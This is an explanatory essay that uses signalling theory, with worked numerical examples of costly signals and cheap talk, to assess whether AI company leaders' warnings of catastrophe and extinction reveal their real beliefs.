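# Are AI companies' catastrophe warnings costly signals or cheap talk?

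## The warnings and what they might reveal

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Since 2023 their leaders have issued catastrophe warnings, which are public statements that advanced AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Meanwhile, the companies have kept scaling, which means training ever more capable models with more computing power, data and research effort. Some listeners think the warnings are sincere, while others see them as a sales pitch or a bid for rules that would benefit the leading companies.

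Signalling theory, a part of economics and game theory, is about when a statement or act reveals what the person behind it privately knows or believes. The question here is how much the companies' warnings should change the beliefs of someone who cannot see inside the companies, which is separate from how large the danger is.

### Who has warned of what

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names three chief executives of leading labs among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed,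 but leaders from Meta did not. In all, more than 350 researchers and executives signed, according to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that contains no probability, date or promise. Its web page lists the signatories' job titles, but they signed as individuals, and no company signed. The signatures are therefore somewhere between personal and official, though few readers will distinguish the views of OpenAI's head from those of the company.

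Leaders have given numbers mostly when interviewers pressed them. People in the industry call such a number a p(doom), for "probability of doom", but disagree on what counts as doom. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Asked for a figure at a conference in Washington in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling future, which suggests a rough sense of the odds rather than a calculation. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has given a figure as high as 20%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he was optimistic but called the underlying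 risk "actually pretty high".

Altman's position is less clear. When stopped on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2026, he called the odds that AI wipes out humanity "very low" and refused to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. The two remarks are compatible, since a very low risk of losing everyone may still be too high, but people who heard only one would form different impressions of his views depending on which they heard. A chief executive who discusses the company's technology in an interview is in practice speaking for the company, even when giving a personal guess about the risk.

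These estimates began to reach a mass audience after Tuesday 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Another of his posts, which Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), is more relevant here because it is about belief. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. He added that executives and senior researchers tone down their phrasing for the press and express fear in private. Coxon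 was not speaking for any company by then, and he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend) at Anthropic, backed him. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote in a post that Zeteo reproduced in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at the company, then wrote in his own thread that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

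The three men spoke in different capacities. Marks opened by saying that he was writing for himself and not his employer. Hubinger's post had no such disclaimer. His "I personally think" applies to the 10% figure, but the "we" who earnestly believe could be his team, the company or the whole field. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company's official reply, in which a spokesperson said that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that the industry should adopt a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. That reply is much milder than the staff posts, but the company and its staff are closer than this suggests, because Amodei had already given a higher figure than Hubinger's, though for a vaguer outcome, and that Saturday he publicly urged the industry to slow down.

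More insiders voiced similar concerns over the following days. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know his own probability for literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes.

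Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Coxon's announcement drew over 100 million views, against 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to a public already angry about data centres, and partly to an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Because this can happen as easily with a false claim as with a true one, the size of Coxon's audience gives no reason to trust him more than Leike.

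### Four things a warning could reveal

If the head of an AI company says that the technology might kill everyone, a listener could infer that the speaker believes the danger is real. The listener could also infer that the product is powerful, since a system that might overpower humanity could presumably handle routine business tasks. Other possible inferences are that the company is responsible, since it admits unwelcome facts, or that it wants regulation. Several of these can be true at once. The critics whose view Axios summarises combine two of them, arguing that the companies talk up their products to raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour the dominant firms.

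A listener can test each conclusion by asking whether the speaker would have been less likely to make the statement if that conclusion were false. The same statement can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" is fairly good evidence that he believes in the danger, because someone who thought it imaginary would have little reason to volunteer that his own field has no answer to it. It is poor evidence that Anthropic is responsible. His candour is some evidence of that, but reckless companies lack plans too, and probably more often than careful ones. The admission gives a customer almost no information about the power of the models on sale, because Hubinger stressed, as City AM reported, that the risk from current models is low and that he is worried about their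 self-improving successors. He also does not request regulation anywhere in the post.

Whether a warning shows even what the speaker believes depends on what the speaker stood to gain from it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The post's wording alone doesn't show which reading is right. A blunder would be strong evidence of what Hubinger thinks, but marketing would reveal much less, because someone who didn't believe the warning would also have had a reason to write it.

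### Sincerity and accuracy

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. Arguments about AI warnings often confuse the two, but philosophers separate them when they define lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement that he or she believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. Someone who says there is no board meeting on Thursday, and believes it, has not lied even if the board does meet that day.

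A sincere warning can be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence. He does not accuse Hubinger and Marks of pretending, and he guesses that a near-religious belief in technological salvation drives the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI and many of their staff. A lobbyist, on the other hand, might privately think extinction talk is nonsense but repeat it to win a licensing rule that shuts out smaller rivals. If AI later escapes human control, the lobbyist's insincere warning will have been right by accident.

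Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, observes that insincerity comes in degrees when speakers are uncertain. An executive who privately puts the risk at 5% but says 25% in public is exaggerating a danger, not inventing one. Hardly any later event could expose the exaggeration. Twenty safe years, for example, would be compatible with either number.

Much of the criticism of these estimates doesn't question the sincerity of the people who give them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% has no data behind it and gains authority from looking scientific. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, gives a range of 10% to 20% himself, but he conceded to CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". That is a good reason to distrust the precision of anyone's p(doom),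 and probably its rough size too, but not to think that Hubinger was faking, since people can report a gut feeling honestly.

Sincerity does bear on accuracy when the speaker has seen something that the listener has not. Axios argues for taking the warnings seriously because company staff work with models that nobody outside has used. This argument has some force, but an earlier survey weakens it. The 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan (2026) cites in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Researchers were therefore reaching figures close to Hubinger's four years before he posted his, without having seen the models of 2026. People who already fear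 AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Knowing that Hubinger is sincere therefore tells a listener what he believes, but only a little about what is in the lab.

### Senders, receivers and signals

Renting a flat illustrates the basic terms of signalling theory. The landlord knows whether the boiler is sound, and the prospective tenant does not. The landlord is the *sender*, the party that makes a statement or acts. The tenant is the *receiver*, who must decide what to conclude from that statement or action. The sender's *type* is the hidden fact about the sender that the receiver wants to learn. In this example there are two types, landlords with good boilers and landlords with bad ones.

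Suppose a landlord tells a prospective tenant that the boiler has never given any trouble. This is *cheap talk*, because the landlord gives up nothing by saying it and isn't bound by it, and the tenant can't check it. Landlords with failing boilers say it as readily as the rest, so the tenant learns nothing from it. When different types behave alike and so don't reveal themselves, the outcome is called *pooling*.

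Now suppose the landlord offers a lease under which no rent is due for any week without heating. The offer risks almost nothing if the boiler is sound, but it could cost most of a winter's rent if the boiler is failing, so a landlord with a failing boiler will probably not make it. The clause is a *costly signal*, meaning one that is informative because a sender of the other type would find it too expensive to copy. If only landlords with good boilers offer it, the outcome is *separating*, which means the two types behave differently and the tenant can tell them apart. The signal works because it is more expensive for one type than for the other. A rebate of five pounds a week would cost both types the same, so landlords with failing boilers would offer it too.

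For catastrophe warnings, the sender is the company and those who speak for it. The receivers are legislators, customers, investors, courts and the public, who use the same warning for different purposes. The type is mainly whether the company believes its warning. This is less clear-cut than with a boiler, because a company's chief executive, board and staff may disagree. Employees who post in a personal capacity are best treated as witnesses to the company's type rather than as senders. When Coxon reports that executives are more frightened in private than in public, a listener can weigh his report like any other witness's evidence.

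Some onlookers reasoned this way in September without using the terminology. Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher, wrote that an honest Anthropic would put the extinction risk in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. He called this "the best test" of whether the company believed it, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Presumably he thought that a statement in a legal filing can cost a company more than a post on X.

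By the same reasoning, the May 2023 statement looks like cheap talk. Signing it cost no money and committed nobody to anything, and outsiders could not check whether the signatories believed it. Still, the companies did not all send the same signal. The leaders of Amodei's and Hassabis's companies signed, while Meta's leaders did not. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has called an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This pattern is what one would expect if signing reflected belief at least a little. But one abstention is thin evidence, and Meta may have had commercial reasons to avoid talk of extinction.

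## How a cost can make a statement believable

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic behind the landlord's no-heat clause in a 1973 paper about hiring. An employer can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence assumed, for the sake of argument, that education teaches nothing useful at work. The textbook chapter *Signalling* explains that the model depends on education costing able workers less than it costs the others, because they find studying easier.

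In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 unit of output each, more able workers produce 2, and employers pay workers what they expect them to produce. If employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else, qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker a half. If the requirement is 1.5 units, qualifying costs a less able worker 1.5 and a more able worker 0.75, so only the more able workers gain by doing it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. Employers can therefore tell which workers are more able, even though education is assumed not to make anyone more productive.

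Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested a similar idea about animals, that a peacock's tail attracts mates because it is a handicap, and a male that survives with it must be strong. Many biologists doubted that this could work until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In Grafen's model, a handicap is an honest signal if it burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

A believable signal need not be very costly for an honest sender. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the example of the Thomson's gazelle, which leaps high into the air when it sees a predator. A fit gazelle already has the strength to do this because it needs it to escape, but a weak one would struggle to copy the leap. A poisonous frog's bright colours are easier to fake, and some harmless frogs have them too. Rosenstock treats costliness and difficulty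 of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing.

### How long a delay would have to be

The same reasoning gives an exact condition for when an AI company's warning is believable. Suppose a company warns that its next model could be dangerous and postpones the release by *d* weeks to do more safety work. It may be a believing company, which thinks the warning is true, or a disbelieving one. Being believed is worth *R* to either type, perhaps because regulators trust the company more or researchers want to work there. Each week of delay costs a disbelieving company *c* in lost sales. A believing company loses the same sales but values the added safety at *v* a week, so its net cost is *c* − *v* a week.

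For the delay to reveal what the company believes, a disbelieving company must not profit from copying it. The total cost to that company, *d* × *c*, must therefore be at least *R*. The delay must also be worth making for a believing company, so *d* × (*c* − *v*) must be at most *R*. Dividing through gives the range of delays that separate the two types:

*R* / *c* ≤ *d* ≤ *R* / (*c* − *v*)

With *R* = 30, *c* = 10 and *v* = 6, the shortest delay that works is 30/10, or 3 weeks, and the longest is 30/4, or 7.5 weeks. The table shows what each type would gain or lose overall if the delay convinced people.

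| Length of delay | Disbelieving company | Believing company | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 30 − 20 = +10 | 30 − 8 = +22 | Both |
| 5 weeks | 30 − 50 = −20 | 30 − 20 = +10 | Only the believing company |
| 8 weeks | 30 − 80 = −50 | 30 − 32 = −2 | Neither |

A two-week delay would cost money, but a listener couldn't infer belief from it, because a company would make it whether or not it believed its warning. Only a company that believed its warning would gain overall from a five-week delay, so a listener who sees one can infer belief. These numbers are invented, so judging whether a real delay, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, was long enough would require estimates of *R*, *c* and *v* for that company.

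The five-week delay works because of the differential cost, which is the difference between what a signal costs a sincere sender and what it costs an insincere one. If *v* is zero, delaying costs both types 10 a week, and the range shrinks to a single point at three weeks, where neither type cares whether it delays. Raising the cost to 100 a week for both only moves that point to about two days, and the two types still have no reason to behave differently.

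A cost alone therefore doesn't show that a warning is sincere. A catastrophe warning may frighten off some customers, but if a company would lose the same customers and gain the same trust whether or not it believed the warning, then sincere and insincere companies will both issue it or both keep quiet. Anyone who cites the harm to the companies as evidence of sincerity also has to show that a company that didn't believe its own warning would have been harmed more or gained less.

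A company for which *v* exceeds *c* would delay even if nobody noticed, and there would be no upper limit on the delay it would accept. But a company can expect a catastrophe and still have a low *v*, because *v* measures only the safety that a week's delay adds. If it expects its rivals to release an equally dangerous model anyway, it may put *v* near zero, however frightened it is, so its refusal to delay wouldn't show that it was insincere.

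### Costs now, costs later and costs for breaking a promise

A company can also back its words without giving anything up at the time. In a 1997 paper about how states can convince a rival that they would fight, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two methods. A state can sink costs, by spending something now that it won't get back whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, by doing something that will hurt it if it backs down, such as making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Tying hands creates a contingent cost, which the sender bears only if it fails to do what it announced.

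*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argues that there are two more mechanisms besides these. The four differ in when the costs fall and whether they depend on what the sender does afterwards. Sunk costs fall at the start, whatever the sender does next. Tied-hands costs fall later and depend on what the sender does. Instalment costs also fall later but are due regardless, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the sender recovers some or all of them by keeping its word. The table gives imaginary examples for an AI company.

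| Kind of cost | When the company pays | What keeping its word changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | Nothing | It deletes a finished model that it could have sold |
| Instalment | Over time | Nothing | It signs a binding ten-year contract to pay for outside inspectors |
| Reducible | At the start | It gets money back | It deposits $1 billion with a trustee, who returns the money if the company tests its next model before release |
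| Contingent (tied hands) | Later, if at all | It avoids the cost | It signs a contract to pay $1 billion if it releases its next model untested |

Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. Quek points out that building a nuclear base in an ally's country is a sunk cost and running it is an instalment cost. Reducible costs can look trivial from outside. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo Bay. This did little to improve America's chances in battle, but it would have reduced the cost of a war, which made the threat of one more believable.

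A cost that applies only if a company breaks a promise can separate companies that believe their own warnings from those that don't, because the two differ in how likely they are to incur it. Suppose a company promises to test a model before releasing it, and would forfeit 50 if it broke the promise. A company that doesn't believe its warnings is eager to launch and thinks it has an 80% chance of breaking the promise, so its expected cost is 40. A company that believes its warnings puts the chance at 10%, so its expected cost is 5. If being believed is worth 30 to each company, only the second makes the promise. With a penalty of 30, the expected costs fall to 24 and 3, so both companies make the promise and it no longer separates them.

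A company that doesn't believe its own warning might also make the promise and keep it, just to avoid the penalty. Listeners would learn nothing about its beliefs, but it would at least have tested the model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, similarly distinguishes measures that convey information about a sender's intentions from measures that change the sender's incentives. A regulator may be content with the change in behaviour, but someone who wants to know what the company believes needs a measure that conveys information.

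Quek also tested how the four kinds of cost affect ordinary people, using 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Different groups read about different kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 when the cost was 0, 2.99 when it was 2 and 4.27 when it was 10. The drop from 3.42 to 2.99 could be chance, but the low cost clearly didn't make the threat more believable. Contingent costs produced the same pattern. Instalment costs had a weaker effect, and the difference between ratings at costs of 0 and 10 could also have been chance.

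Reducible costs did better. Ratings rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95 as the cost went up, so even a small refundable payment helped. Quek suggests that people find it natural for a sender to follow through to get its money back. Participants were judging imaginary countries and were told the cost as a number, whereas someone judging an AI company has to estimate it. Still, the results suggest that a token sacrifice by an AI company might persuade people no better than words alone, unless the company would recover it by keeping its promise.

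Another weakness of instalments is that the sender may stop paying them. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly intelligent AI, left in May 2024. He said he had realised that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By Leike's account, listeners who had treated that promise as a costly signal had credited OpenAI with a cost it never fully bore.

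### When the condition fails

The separating condition applies when both types value being believed equally. Suppose instead that the disbelieving company is about to sell shares and would gain 80 from a reputation for honesty, while the believing company would still gain 30. Deterring the disbelieving company would take a delay of at least 8 weeks, but the believing company would accept at most 7.5, so no delay separates them. With these costs, separation is impossible when being believed is worth more than two and a half times as much to the disbelieving company as to the believing one.

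A difference in *R* can also work the other way, separating the types even when delay costs both the same. If both pay 10 a week, but the believing company values being believed at 60 and the disbelieving one at 30, any delay between 3 and 6 weeks separates them. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains signals of resolve similarly, since senders who care less about an issue are less willing to pay to be taken seriously on it. It isn't obvious which type of AI company values being believed more. A company that fears catastrophe may badly want legislators to listen, but one that doesn't may want the sales and the share price just as badly.

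Listeners must also be able to see the cost. A company gains no trust by secretly holding back a model, so it will do so only when it thinks the delay is worthwhile for its own sake. Even when a decision is public, its cost can be hard to estimate. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the general public because of its hacking abilities, and published a 244-page document about the model. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had restricted access, but not how much revenue it had given up or how much the selected partners who did get access were worth to it.

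Even a visible cost may fail to persuade. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* reports three earlier experiments in which Quek gave some participants a strong reason to stand firm and let them pay to show it. They were more likely to pay than the others, as the theory of sunk-cost signals predicts, but the receivers did not back down as the payers expected.

A $50 million donation to safety research could ruin a start-up, but a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice it. If listeners don't know how much a sum matters to the sender, they can't tell whether the company is sincere or just rich enough to spare the money. Delaying a product release is a more reliable signal than spending a fixed sum, because a company with bigger sales generally loses more for each week of delay.

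The sender's circumstances may change too. Patell and Guest, who write about governments, warn that a penalty that looks enormous today could seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. They add that the sender's type may also change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. Both warnings seem to apply to AI companies, whose value and leadership can change a great deal between making a promise and having to keep it.

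Sometimes the most convincing sender gives no signal. Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To called this countersignalling in their 2002 paper *Too Cool for School?*. In their model, senders are of low, medium or high quality, and receivers already have some rough information about them, such as a reference from a former employer. Medium-quality senders signal so that nobody mistakes them for low-quality ones. High-quality senders can trust their references to prevent that, and they distinguish themselves from medium-quality senders by not signalling. For instance, a recent graduate might list exam results on a CV, while an eminent professor wouldn't.

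By this logic, an AI company with a strong safety record might issue few warnings because the officials who deal with it already know that it takes the danger seriously. A company that thought the danger imaginary might also issue few. Meta's leaders did not sign the May 2023 extinction statement, which could in principle fit either explanation, but their chief AI scientist's public dismissal of the danger makes disbelief more likely.

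### *Decoding Intentions* and the two companies it compared

*Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, was the first sustained attempt to study real AI companies in these terms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023. It was written mainly for policymakers, and its three case studies cover military AI, governments' democratic commitments, and how companies release large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

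"Decoding Intentions" gives AI examples for each of Quek's four categories. A public commitment to test models ties the sender's hands. Investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Instalment costs come from long-running verification of AI systems, or from tools that track how data centres use AI chips. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, because it may pay for itself over time.

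Their definition of a costly signal is narrower than these categories because it covers only statements and actions for which the sender will incur a cost "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat. This includes contingent costs but excludes sunk costs, which are lost whether or not the sender backs down. The definition also leaves out differential cost, which matters for some of the examples. Interpretable models might repay the investment by being easier to fix and sell, which would give a company with no fear of catastrophe a reason to build them too.

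The company case study contrasts two decisions. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it also published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the tests it had run. Researchers generally welcomed it. But according to the case study, the card did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier, overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly quiet research preview, not a message about safety, but its success alarmed competitors, and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

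Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner praised Anthropic for avoiding "the frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, and treated the revenue it might have lost as an instalment cost. On Quek's definitions, however, any revenue lost before outsiders learned of the delay was a sunk cost, and only later losses were instalment costs.

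It is harder to tell whether the delay revealed Anthropic's beliefs, because a company unworried about catastrophe might also have waited, to improve an unfinished product or to let a rival find out whether people wanted chatbots at all. The delay would be strong evidence of concern only if those other motives were weak and the lost revenue was large. The comparison is more persuasive about how the two companies affected the race between developers, which is the subject of most of the authors' criticism of ChatGPT's launch.

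The comparison caused trouble at OpenAI, because Toner sat on the board that controlled the company. Sam Altman called to tell her that the paper "could cause problems" at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, was investigating OpenAI's data collection. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write the board an apology, which Altman accepted. He later emailed OpenAI executives that he had reprimanded her and that the two of them were not "on the same page on the damage of all this". These details come from *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Altman also tried to have Toner removed from the board that October, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023).

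Accounts differ about how Altman went about it. People with knowledge of the conversations told the New York Times that Altman had called other directors and said Tasha McCauley, another board member, wanted Toner gone. McCauley told her colleagues this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. In a May 2024 podcast interview reported by Hetzner, Toner said Altman had lied to directors to push her out. In May 2026 McCauley testified about the episode at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes.

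The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Toner said in 2024 that the directors were already discussing whether to fire him when the dispute over the paper broke out, so the paper shouldn't be described as the cause of his dismissal. At the trial she blamed a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims concerned OpenAI's shift from charity to profit, so the verdict doesn't establish whose account of the conversations about Toner was right.

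Altman's email does suggest that *R* is well above zero. He thought an academic comparison of safety records could damage OpenAI while a regulator was watching, so he evidently considered a reputation for safety worth protecting. A listener can infer little from this about whether he feared catastrophe, since a company head who didn't would have wanted the same reputation. The aftermath also illustrates the shift in type that Patell and Guest describe. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman left the board under the deal that brought him back, so anyone relying on that board's commitments would have had to start again with the new board.

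### Conduct that nobody meant as a signal

Five months before *Decoding Intentions*, Rosenstock argued that anyone judging an AI company should look well beyond its stated commitments. Rosenstock's term "beneficence signalling" includes any way developers show that their technology and methods are good for society. This covers press releases and ethical principles, as well as whatever a company visibly does, declines to do or leaves unsaid. Companies can't choose which of these their audiences treat as evidence. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT and the system card fits this argument well.

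Rosenstock objects to concentrating on promises for two reasons. First, everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it, so the receiver has to keep closing loopholes. Second, a statement can be honest for the people who wrote it and still be useless as a guide to what their company will do. A safety team might draft sincere principles that the sales department can overrule. Similarly, Evan Hubinger's declaration that "we" believe AI could kill everyone could be sincere without indicating what Anthropic will decide to build next.

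Imbrie, Daniels and Toner would accept much of this. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists among its lessons that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. They disagree with Rosenstock more about what a receiver can learn. *Decoding Intentions* asks how policymakers can "credibly reveal and assess intentions", while Rosenstock maintains that nobody can detect intentions and would rather look for signs of how a company is likely to behave. Those signs may be enough for a regulator, but they are less useful to someone deciding how worried to be about AI, who wants to know whether the people closest to the technology believe what they say about it.

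Conduct should be tested in the same way as a promise. A company might postpone a model because it fears a catastrophe, because the software is faulty or because it is short of chips. A delay is evidence of fear only to the extent that unworried companies delay less often. Receivers can weaken this evidence by rewarding it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If regulators favoured companies that publish long system cards, for example, companies would publish them whether or not the test results worried them.

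## When talk that costs nothing still informs

Cheap talk can still inform when the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. The landlord's praise of the boiler tells the tenant nothing, because every landlord wants a signature, whatever state the boiler is in. But suppose a landlord has two empty flats, one of them above a bar, and wants tenants who will stay for years. That landlord has good reason to tell a light sleeper which flat is noisy, so the tenant can believe the warning even though it is also cheap talk.

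Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, attribute the mistake of thinking that cheap talk can't inform to a verbal confusion. Talk is cheap in the sense that the words themselves don't affect anyone's payoff, but people act on what they hear, and the speaker may care a great deal how they act. In their main example, a firm, Rayco, is hiring a worker, Sally, for one of two jobs. One needs high ability, and the other suits someone of low ability because an able person would find it boring. If Sally is happier in the job that fits her, she will tell Rayco how able she is, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and Rayco learns nothing.

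Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the general rule that cheap talk can't change what the receiver does if every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible responses in the same order. An AI company that wanted as little regulation as possible, or as much as possible, however dangerous its models were, would be like Sally when she wants the better-paid job regardless. But a company that wants strict rules for dangerous models and light rules for harmless ones has some reason to tell legislators the truth.

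Even then, listeners may ignore the speaker. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to say anything meaningful, and Rayco is then right to ignore her. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that in practice listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Someone who dismisses every AI warning as marketing, whatever its wording, skips that second step. If all listeners did the same, executives would have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the warnings would become as uninformative as listeners had assumed.

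Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. In one bargaining experiment, participants who could talk freely reached better deals than the theoretical maximum for people with private information, which suggests that some of them told the truth when lying would have earned them more. In models of cheap talk, the sender lies whenever it is profitable, so these models may understate how informative an honest executive's words are.

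Cheap talk can also coordinate people. Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) describe villagers deciding whether to join a hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins. Each villager privately knows how much effort hunting would take, which may be slightly more than success is worth. Without talking, nobody hunts. If they first call out "yes" or "no", everyone for whom success is worth the effort can say yes, and they all hunt if nobody says no. An AI executive who offers to slow down if rivals do the same is making a similar announcement. But unlike a villager, who gains nothing from a false yes, an AI company might gain a lead by persuading its rivals to stop and then carrying on.

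### How a biased company can still tell the truth

An AI company's interests probably depend partly on the truth but don't exactly match a government's. Crawford and Sobel analysed this kind of case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their sender knows the true state of the world and wants a response somewhat different from the one that would be best for the receiver.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1. The company knows the level, and the government knows only that every level is equally likely. The government chooses how strict to be, also from 0 to 1, and wants its strictness to equal the danger. The company wants the strictness to exceed the danger by 0.1, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

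Exact reports don't work here because the company can add back whatever the government subtracts. If the government took the company's figure at face value, a company that saw a danger of 0.2 would report 0.3. If the government learned to subtract 0.1, the company would report 0.4.

Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer messages avoid this problem, because the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the company has two messages, "low" and "high", and switches from one to the other at a danger of *x*. A government that hears "low" knows only that the danger is between 0 and *x*, so its best response is the midpoint, *x*/2. If it hears "high", its best response is (1 + *x*)/2. A company that sees a danger of exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two messages, so the response it wants, *x* + 0.1, must be halfway between those two responses:

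*x* + 0.1 = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = ¼ + *x*/2

This gives *x* = 0.3. The company says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The government responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figures for this case.

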